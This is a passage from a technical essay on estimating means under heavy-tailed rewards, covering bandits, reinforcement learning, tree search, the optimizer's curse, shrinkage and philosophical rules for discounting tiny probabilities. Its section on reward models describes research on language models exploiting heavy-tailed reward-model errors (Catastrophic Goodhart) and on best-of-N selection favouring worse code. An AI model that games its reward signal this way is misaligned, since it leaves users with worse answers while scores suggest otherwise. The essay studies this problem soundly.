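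The resulting regret is of order d^((3q−2)/(2q)) · n^(1/q), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features and q = 1.5, the factor depending on d is about 46, compared with 100 in the best earlier bound. Tajdini and colleagues also prove a lower bound, where this factor is about 22, so a gap remains. Several papers had treated the problem as solved because an earlier lower bound seemed to match the known algorithms. Tajdini and colleagues point out that the example used to prove that bound had rewards whose moments grew with d. Their own example again uses options whose reward is usually zero and occasionally large.

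### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, each action yields a reward, as in a bandit, but it also affects later rounds by moving the agent to a new state, which determines what it can do next. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn to act in such processes from experience. In *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhuang and Sui (2021) modified two standard algorithms to use robust estimates of the mean reward. They believe they were the first to study Markov decision processes with heavy-tailed rewards. Analyses usually treat the state transitions as harder to learn than the rewards, since the transitions contribute regret of order √n. Zhuang and Sui prove that if the rewards have finite moments only up to an order q below 2, learning the rewards contributes regret of order n^(1/q), which eventually exceeds the regret from the transitions.

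They also tested their methods on simulated tasks, using noise with a finite mean and infinite variance. In two small processes, with results averaged over 30 runs, two standard algorithms earned more at first but settled on inferior policies, while the robust versions later found better ones. A third standard algorithm, whose confidence widths were valid for the sample mean, soon chose actions at random. In MountainCar, a common control task, a neural-network version truncated rewards at a threshold that rose with experience. Over 24 runs, it outperformed versions that left rewards unmodified or clipped them at −5 and +5.

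These experiments suited truncation because the noise was symmetric about the mean. Extreme rewards in the two directions cancelled out, so discarding them introduced little bias. A task where a rare, extreme reward accounts for most of the value would have been a harder test.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, work with losses instead of rewards and allow an adversary to change the loss distributions over time. Their algorithm truncates the losses at a threshold τ and then subtracts a bonus of σ^q/τ^(q−1), where σ^q now bounds the average of |loss|^q. The bonus is the most that the discarded losses could contribute to the mean, so subtracting it gives the most optimistic estimate of an action's loss that the missing information allows. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its regret grows roughly as n^(1/q) against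 an adversary, and only as log n when the distributions stay fixed.

If the agent must also learn the transitions, Chen and colleagues need the further assumption that the truncated mean of the losses is not negative at any threshold. A one-in-a-million loss of 10^9 meets this condition. The rare-prize gamble, whose prize is a loss of −10^9, violates it unless the designer first adds at least 1,000 to every loss.

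*Quantile of Means* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2026) removes the confidence width altogether. Its estimator divides the data into batches and averages each one, as median-of-means does, but then takes a low quantile of the averages instead of the median. With losses, a low estimate is optimistic, so it encourages the agent to keep trying an action it knows little about. The method relies on the fact that, for any non-negative distribution with a finite mean, dividing a batch's sum by one more than its number of samples gives a value below the true mean with probability at least 1/13. For δ = 0.01, the estimator uses 120 batches and takes the second-lowest average. About nine or more of the 120 averages should be below the true mean, so the second-lowest almost certainly is.

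The agent plans backwards from the last step, computing this quantile for every state and action. Cassel and Rosenberg prove that its regret is of order √n, with a factor that depends on the variance, and that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their main theorem assumes non-negative losses with a bounded total, and they have not tested the method in experiments.

This optimism is harmful when the agent learns by acting in the real world. Suppose a safe action always loses 1, while a dangerous one has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^9 and otherwise loses nothing. The second-lowest average stays at zero until at least 119 of the 120 batches contain a disaster. The agent needs about 510 million trials for an even chance of that, and those trials will include about 510 disasters. In a simulator, the same trials use only computing time.

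The table compares the worst-case regret bounds, leaving out logarithms and most factors for the size of the problem.

| Method | Setting | Assumption | Regret after n rounds or episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | Bandit | Moment of order q | n^(1/q) |
| Ye and colleagues | Contextual bandit | Bounded noise, known variance σ² | σ√n |
| Tajdini and colleagues | Linear bandit, d features | Moment of order q | d^((3q−2)/(2q)) · n^(1/q) |
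| Zhuang and Sui | Markov decision process | Moment of order q | √n + n^(1/q) |
| Chen and colleagues | Same, with changing losses and unknown transitions | Moment of order q, non-negative truncated means | √n + n^(1/q) |
| Cassel and Rosenberg | Markov decision process | Non-negative losses with a bounded total | √n |

### Passing values up a search tree

A planner with a simulator can combine bandit selection with a tree of possible futures. Each node of the tree is a state, and its branches are the available actions. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes the standard algorithm, UCT, which chooses a branch at each node by an upper confidence bound and passes the average return of the rollouts up to the parent node. After n visits, the value of a node is

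X̄ = Σ (Tᵢ/n) · X̄ᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the number of times the planner chose action i there and X̄ᵢ is the average return that followed. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) gives this formula. If seven visits to one branch averaged 3 and three visits to another averaged 1, the node's value is 2.4, which is also the plain average of the ten returns. Expected values have the same property: the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. The planner can therefore forget the individual returns and keep one number per branch.

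Trimmed means and medians don't have this property. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an accident that costs 1,000. The expected cost is 1,000. If the planner trims 1% from each end of the cost distribution at every step, it removes every accident and estimates the total cost as zero, even though 63% of complete trajectories contain at least one accident. If it instead trims 1% from each end of the distribution of total costs, its estimate is about 975.

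Adding up the median loss of each step can underestimate the median total loss, even with only two steps. If each step independently has a 30% chance of a loss of 1, the median loss at each step is 0, but the median total loss is 1, because there is a 51% chance of at least one loss.

Trimming at every step can also keep an event that trimming the whole plan would remove. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of entering a dangerous area, where there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The overall probability of the loss is 0.5%, so trimming 1% of complete trajectories removes it and gives an estimated loss of 0. Inside the dangerous area, the loss has a 5% probability, so trimming 1% there removes only part of it. Trimming again at the first step gives an estimated loss of about 3.7, compared with a true mean of 5. The trimmed value of a plan therefore depends on how finely the designer divides it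 into steps, even if the possible outcomes and their probabilities stay the same.

The planner could avoid this by storing complete returns and trimming only at the root of the tree. But it would have no trimmed values for the states further down, and it needs those values to decide which branches to explore and how to act when it reaches those states.

An estimator that converges to the mean avoids the problem in the long run, because a node's mean can be computed from its children's means. Cassel and Rosenberg's method takes a quantile of batch averages at every step, and these averages all approach the mean as the batches grow. In practice, deep nodes may have too few visits for this to help. If there are ten actions at each step and the planner divides 10,000 rollouts evenly, a node three steps down gets only ten rollouts, while the trimmed mean at δ = 0.01 needs at least 82. The returns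 at a node also aren't independent draws from one distribution, because the planner's later choices change as the search goes on. Bubeck and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to dependent rewards.

Some tree-search methods replace the average for other reasons. The average includes returns from poor actions that the planner tried only to explore, so *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* uses a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum. For two equally visited actions worth 1 and 10, the average is 5.5 and the power mean with exponent 4 is about 8.4. The power mean gives large values more influence, whereas a robust estimator would limit their influence.

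*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) combines the power mean with robustness to errors in the planner's simulator. At each node, the planner uses the worst expected reward and the worst expected next value among all models within a set distance of the simulator. This does not protect it from heavy tails, and the analysis assumes bounded rewards.

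### Nested risk targets

If a designer wants the planner's choices to depend on the tail itself, the planner needs more than an average at each branch. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) store an estimated distribution of returns for every action in the tree. They judge each action by its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction τ of its outcomes. A sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0 have the same mean, but for any τ up to one half, the sure option has a CVaR of 5 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0.

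Trinh and colleagues define the value of a whole plan step by step, starting from the end:

1. At the maximum search depth, the value of a state is the CVaR of the returns from a fixed rollout policy.
2. One step earlier, each action has a distribution over its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The action's value is the CVaR of that distribution.
3. The value of the state is the value of its best action, and the calculation continues back to the root.

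When τ is 1, CVaR is the mean and this is ordinary expected-value planning. For smaller τ, as Trinh and colleagues point out, the nested value differs from the CVaR of the total return. The difference can be very large. In the 100-step plan with accidents, suppose τ is 1% and there is no discounting. The worst 1% of outcomes at each step is an accident, so the nested calculation counts one at every step and gives a cost of 100,000, although the probability of 100 accidents is 10^−200. The worst 1% of complete trajectories average only 4.4 accidents, a cost of about 4,400. Trimming 1% at each step, by contrast, counted no accidents.

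Trinh and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the error in the root value shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of rollouts. In their experiments, storing distributions improved the worst returns and reduced catastrophic outcomes on tasks where the safest plan did not have the highest mean.

A planner of this kind would reject the rare-prize gamble for almost any τ below 1, because the worst outcomes are all zeros. It would also reject a plan that yields 2 except for a one-in-a-million loss of 10^9, if its estimate accounted for the loss. At τ = 0.5, that plan's value is about −1,998, twice as bad as its mean, while a symmetric trimmed mean with a fixed 1% trim would give 2.

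## Overestimated plans and errors in the planner's model

When a planner compares many plans, it is likely to have overestimated the value of the one it ranks highest, through luck in the rollouts or an error in the model. The largest overestimates tend to come from a few extreme returns, which is probably the best argument for using robust estimators in planning.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive.

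Suppose three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner that trusts that estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller if the options differ in value. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to an earlier paper, which had given 0.22. The planner then picks the best option 73% of the time. With more options, extreme errors are more likely. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the disappointment at about two standard deviations for 30 equal options. For 1,000, it is about 3.2.

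Disappointment alone does not mean the planner chose badly. If all three options are worth 0, it loses nothing by choosing the one it overrated. Overestimation does harm when some estimates are much noisier than others, because a poor plan with a noisy estimate can then score higher than a better plan whose estimate is more precise.

### A thousand copies of the rare-prize gamble

Heavy tails make the curse worse. Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans, each a separate copy of the rare-prize gamble, and runs 10,000 rollouts of each. The ten million rollouts will contain about ten prizes, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000. Any plan with a prize in its rollouts has a sample mean of at least 100,000, so the planner almost certainly picks one of those, even though its true mean is 1,000. The overestimate is about ten standard errors, compared with 3.2 if the errors were normal.

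A plan with a sure value of 5,000 would be better than any of the gambles. The planner would wrongly reject it in about 1% of cases when comparing it with one gamble, but nearly every time when comparing it with 1,000.

Most robust estimators prevent this mistake. At δ = 0.00001 for each plan, the median-of-means uses 93 blocks, and the trimmed mean drops 13 returns from each end. Even five prizes can't move either estimate from 0, so the planner takes the 5,000. Catoni's estimator gives about 14,800 for a plan that showed one prize, so a planner that uses it still makes the mistake.

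The drawback of this protection is that the planner values every gamble at 0. If the alternative is a sure 1 instead of a sure 5,000, it takes the 1 and passes up a gamble worth 1,000. One plan's 10,000 rollouts aren't enough for a much better estimate. The planner has ten million rollouts in total, but a method that estimates each plan separately doesn't use the rollouts from other plans.

### Bayesian shrinkage

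Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. The planner starts with a prior, a distribution for how good plans of this kind usually are, and moves each estimate towards the prior's mean. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate x has a normal error with variance s², the adjusted value is

(τ² x + s² m) / (τ² + s²).

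The adjustment barely changes a precise estimate but moves a very noisy one close to m. The adjusted value is the average true value of a plan given everything the planner has seen. If the prior is right, the true value of the plan with the highest adjusted value will therefore match that adjusted value on average.

The correction can also change which option ranks first. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. It also describes a beer-rating site that adjusts each beer's score by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Applying that rule to the restaurants lowers the first to 3.97 and the second to 4.70, so the second ranks higher.

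The planner can often learn the prior from the plans themselves, which statisticians call a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar paper published a year later, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), whose author co-wrote the later paper. For the 1,000 gambles, the average return over all ten million rollouts is about 1,000, with a standard error of about 316. The plans' sample means have a standard deviation of about 10,000, which is no more than sampling error would produce if the plans were identical. The planner therefore has no evidence that the plans differ, so it sets τ² close to zero and values every plan at about 1,000.

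| Method | Estimate for a plan that showed one prize | Choice against a sure 5,000 | Choice against a sure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 100,000 | Gamble (wrong) | Gamble (right) |
| Catoni's estimator | 14,800 | Gamble (wrong) | Gamble (right) |
| Median-of-means or trimmed mean | 0 | Sure 5,000 (right) | Sure 1 (wrong) |
| Shrinkage towards the average of all plans | about 1,000 | Sure 5,000 (right) | Gamble (right) |

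"Right" here means right by expected value. This works only if the planner pools the sample means. If it first replaced each sample mean with a robust estimate, the pooled average would be 0, losing the information about the prizes.

Shrinkage did well here because the plans were alike. Suppose instead that ten of the plans pay the prize once in 10,000 rollouts and the other 990 never pay. The planner would again see about ten prizes, but a plan that showed one would be worth 100,000, and valuing it at 1,000 would undervalue it by a factor of 100. The planner might be able to tell the two cases apart, since two or three of the ten good plans would probably show more than one prize, whereas among identical copies there is only about a 5% chance that any plan does. With less data, it would have to rely on its prior. GiveWell concedes that the right comparison group is often unclear. A deworming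 charity, for example, could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general.

### Shrinkage and Pascal's mugging

GiveWell also applies the formula to Pascal's mugging. Let the prior for the value of an action have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is then

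X / (X² + 1),

which is about 0.1 for X = 10 and 0.001 for X = 1,000. Beyond X = 1, the more the mugger promises, the less the promise is worth.

This result depends heavily on the normal prior, under which very valuable actions are almost impossible. If the prior has power-law tails in both directions with an exponent of 2.1, the adjusted value falls only as X^(−0.1), so a claim a thousand times larger still has about half the adjusted value. With an exponent below 2, the adjusted value rises with the size of the claim. A planner that faces heavy-tailed outcomes can't simply assume a normal prior, because that would nearly rule out the extreme outcomes it needs to account for.

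The result also requires the error to grow in proportion to the claim. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) puts the error in the probability instead. Some muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and others a 10^−20 chance. Pascal meets both kinds equally often and can't tell them apart, so his guess is no better than chance. Each mugger promises enough happy life that Pascal estimates the offer's expected value at 1.5 days. If he guesses the higher probability, the true expected value is about 0.75 days, and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, so the true expected value is about 7,500 days, and Pascal should pay even though this mugger seems less honest.

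In Russell's models, correcting for error multiplies the value of an offer by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so a large enough promise can outweigh the correction however small the factor is. In GiveWell's model, larger promises are also less reliable, so a larger promise can't outweigh the correction. Which model fits depends on where the estimate of the prize came from. A mugger can promise more without any effort, so the size of the promise is poor evidence of the size of the prize, but a planner that has calculated the size of a prize from well-tested physics may be unsure only about its probability.

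### Estimates that rarely exceed the true mean

A planner without a credible prior can protect itself by making overestimates rare. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart require an estimator μ̂ to satisfy

P(μ̂ > μ) ≤ e^(−λ),

where λ is log(1/δ). With δ = 0.00001 for each of 1,000 plans, there is at least a 99% chance that the chosen plan is worth at least its estimate, however the planner chose it.

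Subtracting a safety margin Δ from the sample mean is a poor guard against overestimates when returns are heavy-tailed. A single return larger than about Δn can raise the sample mean by more than the margin, and the chance of such a return among n rollouts is about n · P(X > Δn). For a power law, this chance falls only as a power of n. Van Parys and Zwart test a distribution with P(X > x) = x^(−3), a mean of 1.5 and a margin of 0.096. With 10,000 rollouts, their formula gives about a 1 in 90,000 chance of an overestimate. For an estimator of their own with the same long-run bias, the chance is roughly e^(−110).

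Variance regularisation subtracts a margin of √(2λ/n) times the standard deviation of the sampled returns from the sample mean. An outlier raises both the mean and the margin, so overestimates are rare if the variance is finite. Van Parys and Zwart find that the method overcompensates. In the rare-prize gamble with 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.01, one prize raises the sample mean to 100,000 and the margin to about 303,000. The planner's estimate is then about −203,000, lower than the 0 it would have given if no rollout had won the prize.

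Capping the returns avoids both problems, but only if the planner has outside information. In the finite-variance case, Van Parys and Zwart cap each return at √(n/λ), average the results and subtract a correction. They call this a truncated mean, though it is closer to a Winsorised one. The correction depends on an upper bound for the average squared return, which the planner can't work out from the sample. Even if the planner knows the correct figure for the rare-prize gamble, 10^12, the correction at 10,000 rollouts is about 82,500, so the estimate is far below zero.

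### The Kullback–Leibler estimator

Van Parys and Zwart's own estimator, the lowest mean within a Kullback–Leibler distance of λ/n from the sample, needs no such bound. The planner can calculate it without searching through all the permitted distributions:

1. Add a constant α, zero or greater, to every return.
2. Take the geometric mean of the results.
3. Multiply it by e^(−λ/n) and subtract α.
4. Repeat for other values of α and keep the highest answer.

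For each α, the third step gives a lower bound on the means of all permitted distributions. The highest of these bounds equals the lowest permitted mean. Large returns have limited influence because a geometric mean depends on logarithms.

In the ten-return example, where one return is 979, the best α at δ = 0.01 is about 2.1 and the estimate is 2.6. The distribution with that mean gives 979 a probability of about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 10 in the sample. In general, it gives a return x a probability proportional to the share of the sample equal to x, divided by α + x. Large returns therefore keep only a small part of their weight.

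If a huge prize appears once among many zeros, the estimate is approximately the sample mean times δ/e, where e ≈ 2.718. At δ = 0.01, this gives the earlier figure of 370. For each of the 1,000 gambles, however, δ is 0.00001, so the estimate is 0.37. The planner then chooses the guaranteed 1, as it would with the trimmed mean.

Van Parys and Zwart prove that no estimator can meet the same requirement with noticeably less pessimism. If another estimator meets it for every distribution of non-negative returns, then as n grows, the probability approaches 1 that its estimate is no higher than a Kullback–Leibler estimate with a slightly smaller permitted distance. The theorem covers returns with power-law tails and, with a small extension, bounded returns. They also prove that if λ grows more slowly than n, the probability that the Kullback–Leibler estimate falls below the true mean by more than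 a fixed amount shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as for the plain sample mean.

These theorems describe large samples. For a finite n, Van Parys and Zwart prove that the chance of an overestimate is at most

(eλ log n + e²) · e^(−λ).

With 10,000 rollouts and λ = log(1/0.01) = 4.6, this bound is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Proving a 1% limit requires a λ of about 10.2, which lowers the estimate for a plan with one prize among its rollouts from 370 to about 1.4.

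### Plans that can lose a great deal

The Kullback–Leibler estimator requires non-negative returns, so to use it for plans with losses, a designer must assume a worst possible loss. The assumption is very important because the planner adds the size of that loss to every return and subtracts it from the estimate.

Suppose that 10,000 rollouts of a plan all yield 2, but the designer can't rule out a loss of 10^9. At δ = 0.01, one of the permitted distributions has a 0.046% chance of that loss, so the estimate is about −460,000. The planner therefore avoids the plan, whereas a trimmed mean would value it at 2.

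But the estimate would be the same for a harmless plan with the same assumed limit. The allowance for an unseen loss falls below 1 only after about 4.6 billion rollouts. Until then, the planner will prefer almost any plan for which the designer has assumed a tighter limit on losses, so the result depends mostly on the designer's limits. Van Parys and Zwart say that without a limit, a guarantee would need another assumption, such as a finite moment of an order above 1.

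### Contaminated rollouts

Suppose a plan's returns have a true mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but a bug in the simulator occasionally produces a return of 10^9. If this happens in three of 10,000 rollouts, the sample mean is about 300,050. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the sample mean would converge to the faulty simulator's mean. Searching through more plans makes the problem worse, because the planner favors plans with high simulated returns, including those that trigger bugs.

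The trimmed mean has a guarantee for this situation, provided that the planner trims an extra εn returns from each end, where ε is the largest share that may be wrong. Oliveira and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

C · [ν_p ε^((p−1)/p) + ν_q (log(4/δ)/n)^((q−1)/q)],

for every p ≥ 1 and every q from 1 to 2. Here ν_p is the p-th root of the average of |X − μ|^p, and C is a constant that depends on how close the planner comes to trimming everything. The ν_p term covers contamination and the ν_q term covers sampling error. With p = q = 2, the bound becomes

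C · [σ√ε + σ√(log(4/δ)/n)].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sound returns, so σ is 10 in the example, however large the bogus returns are. If the planner allows for ε = 0.001 and sets δ = 0.01, it trims 16 returns from each end. The contamination term is then about 0.32C, and the sampling term is about 0.24C with 10,000 rollouts and 0.024C with a million. If the sound returns have lighter tails, a larger p gives a smaller contamination term. For normal returns with σ = 10, the contamination term is about 0.07C at p = 4.

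This guarantee is much more useful than the one for the rare-prize gamble, where σ was a thousand times the mean. The extreme outcome in that gamble was part of the distribution the planner wanted to estimate, whereas here it is an error and doesn't count towards σ.

The planner cannot determine from the returns alone whether extreme values are errors or real prospects. Three returns of 10^9 in 10,000 could come from a bug, or from a real prize with a probability of about 3 in 10,000, in which case the plan is worth about 300,000. The trimmed mean removes them either way. A designer who chooses ε is judging that outcomes this rare are more likely to be errors than real prospects, and needs evidence about the simulator to support that judgment. Oliveira and colleagues list the need to know ε as a drawback of their result and leave open whether it can be avoided. Lee and colleagues describe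 a contamination error of order σ√ε as optimal when the variance is finite.

The limit on ε also has to hold for the plan the planner chooses. If one plan triggers the bug in 5% of its rollouts, trimming 16 returns leaves 484 bogus ones, and the estimate is about 49 million. A planner that searches widely enough will tend to find such a plan if there is one. Trimming also doesn't help if the model is slightly wrong in every rollout, for example by overstating all returns by a fifth.

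### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

This problem arises in language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The score U is the answer's true value V plus an error X. To keep the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

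*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. The trained model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, while its answers are no better than before. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof works by moving a small amount of probability far into the tail. Suppose the original model produces an error above x with probability x^(−3), and a new model behaves the same way except that one in 10,000 of its answers has an error above a million. The new model's average score is higher by more than 100, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.003. If the original probability were e^(−x), the same change would produce a divergence of about 100.

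Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results as showing that optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

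Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous result was consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. These results suggest light-tailed errors but don't establish them. Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, which they doubt.

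Later work tested a simpler way of using reward models, called best-of-N, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the true value is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the result as N grows depends on the error's tail. Normal errors lead to the best possible answers, errors with exponential tails lead to a plateau above the average, and heavy-tailed errors lead to answers no better than random ones. Without independence, even normal errors can make the choice worse than random if they vary most for bad answers.

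Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, which gives 65 combinations. In six of these, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average. When Starling-7B chose among 32 programs, its choice was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. Starling's scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so a light-tailed score distribution is weak evidence that the highest scores are trustworthy. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores also failed to predict where the problems would occur, so Gui and colleagues had to compare scores with known correct answers. They used half the data to choose a limit on N, which raised accuracy in the six bad cases by about nine points on the other half.

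Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so compressing large scores changes nothing and capping them only creates ties. A robust estimator could help only if each answer had several scores with different errors, for example from separately trained reward models. If all the models overrated the same bad code, their median score would be too high as well. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses the shape of the upper tail of the scores to decide how strongly to favour the highest ones.

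For training, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual penalty with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making a rare answer much more common. In the example with x^(−3) tails, the penalty for the same change rises from 0.003 to about 23 with Rényi divergence of order 2. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model, raising its reward scores to powers as high as the tenth to make them heavy-tailed. Training with the usual penalty was unstable, and higher scores didn't reliably mean better answers according to a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a stress test, since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their main guarantee also assumes tails lighter than any power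 law.

A designer could also cap the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn against capping it when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent's capped rewards, for example, would not reflect how large its biggest gains and losses were.

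## Trimming as a rule for choice rather than for estimation

A planner that knows the exact probability of every outcome of the rare-prize gamble has nothing left to estimate. If it still trims the prize and takes the sure 1, its designer must believe that the mean is the wrong measure of the gamble's worth.

Several philosophers have proposed valuing prospects in this way. They mostly start from puzzles such as Pascal's mugging rather than from statistics, but their rules amount to taking the trimmed mean, Winsorised mean or median of a whole distribution instead of a sample.

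### Ignoring improbable outcomes one at a time

The simplest rule treats any outcome whose probability is below some threshold as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. In the version that Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, the agent removes the improbable outcomes, scales up the other probabilities so that they add to 1, and calculates the expected utility. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the rare-prize gamble is worth 0.

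The rule fails when every outcome is improbable. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a lottery that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random from −1 to some large N. If N is 1,000, the player can lose at most a dollar and wins about 500 dollars on average, so the lottery is clearly worth playing. But each outcome has a probability of only 1 in 1,002, so a threshold of 1 in 500 would remove them all. A lower threshold would keep these outcomes, but a large enough N would put every outcome below that threshold too. Kosonen gives a more extreme case, an ideally sharp dart whose chance of hitting any exact point on the board is zero. If every point yields a different utility, any threshold above zero removes every outcome.

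The verdict can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of ten more years of happy life, which easily passes the threshold as a single outcome but may not if it is split into many slightly different ways those years might go. Kosonen proposes treating outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them, which works here but not for the dart.

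Kosonen also shows that the rule can prefer the worse of two prospects:

| Prospect | $0 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 2% |

B is A with a 1% chance of $10 upgraded to $100. With a threshold of 3%, the agent ignores the $100 in both prospects. A is then worth 10 × 0.50/0.99, or about $5.05, and B is worth 10 × 0.49/0.98, or $5.00. The upgrade lowers B's value because it moves probability from an outcome the agent counts to one it ignores.

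An agent could instead ignore improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. As Pruss points out, this leaves open which outcomes to ignore first. In his lottery, the agent could begin with the losses, with the largest wins or somewhere in the middle, and each starting point would give a different value.

### Tail discounting

Tail discounting sets aside the most extreme outcomes first. Beckstead and Thomas define it with a threshold ε. An outcome is in the right tail of a prospect if the probability of doing at least that well is below ε, and in the left tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below ε. All other outcomes are normal. The value of the prospect is its expected value given that a normal outcome occurs. If two prospects tie, the extreme outcomes break the tie.

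An outcome may lie across the edge of a tail, in which case part of its probability belongs to the tail and part does not. Let Q(u) be the outcome at position u when we line up all the probability from worst to best, so that Q(0.5) is the median. The value is then

(1/(1 − 2ε)) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from ε to 1 − ε.

This is the trimmed mean of the distribution. For a sample of n returns, each given probability 1/n, setting ε = k/n gives the average of the returns after discarding the k largest and k smallest.

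A threshold of 3% removes three percentage points of probability from each end of prospects A and B. Both are left with a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10, so both are worth about $5.11 after trimming. Kosonen breaks the tie by ordinary expected value, which is $6.00 for A and $6.90 for B, so the agent correctly chooses B.

The only real difference between tail discounting and the statistician's trimmed mean is the tie-breaker. With any ε above one in a million, both rules value the rare-prize gamble at 0. The trimmed mean therefore ranks the gamble equal to a sure 0, while tail discounting ranks it slightly higher, but still below any sure gain, even one cent.

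Whether a prize falls in the tail depends on what else might happen. Kosonen notes that an agent may think it has a non-negligible chance of going to heaven whatever it does. The thousand quadrillion happy days that Pascal's mugger offers are then no longer an extreme outcome, so under tail discounting the agent should hand over the wallet. She suggests that the agent could avoid this by trimming the changes a choice makes to a baseline instead of final outcomes.

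### Clipping the extremes

Kosonen's stochastic discounting keeps improbable gains but counts them as smaller ones. To value the possible gains of a prospect, the agent does the following:

1. It multiplies the smallest gain by the probability of gaining at least that much.
2. It takes the difference between that gain and the next smallest, multiplies it by the probability of gaining at least the larger amount, and adds the result.
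3. It continues up the scale and stops when the probability falls below the threshold.

Without the stopping rule, the total would be the ordinary expected value of the gains. The agent values losses the same way and adds the two results. In prospects A and B, the chance of winning at least $10 is 51%. The step from $10 to $100 has a probability below 3%, so the agent leaves it out and counts a win of $100 as a win of $10, which makes each prospect worth $5.10. Kosonen points out that this amounts to replacing every gain above the largest non-negligible one with that gain, as a Winsorised mean does with returns beyond a cut-off.

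Unlike an ordinary Winsorised mean, this rule needs a zero point, because it clips gains and losses separately. Suppose an agent with $2,000 uses a 2% threshold and must choose between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 99% chance of winning $10 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If the agent measures outcomes as changes from its present wealth, it ignores the loss, values the gamble at $9.90 and takes it. If it measures outcomes by final wealth, the gamble leaves it with either $2,010 or $1,000. The rule clips positive amounts only from above, so the loss now counts in full. The agent values the gamble at $1,999.90 and the sure dollar at $2,001, so it refuses the gamble.

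Pruss's proposal uses a threshold ε. Let T be the smallest value that the utility exceeds with a probability of at most ε/2, and let t be the largest value that it falls below with a probability of at most ε/2. The agent replaces every utility above T with T and every utility below t with t, then takes the expected value. The result is a Winsorised mean. Adding a constant to every utility or changing the unit doesn't change how the rule ranks options, so it needs no zero point. In Pruss's lottery the agent clips equally from both ends, so with N = 1,000 the lottery keeps its full value of about 500 dollars.

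Clipping leaves extreme outcomes with slightly more influence than trimming does. In the St. Petersburg game, trimming the top 1/1,024 of outcomes gives a value of about 10. Clipping them gives 11, because the agent still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a prize above the cut-off and counts any such prize as 1,024.

### Median utility

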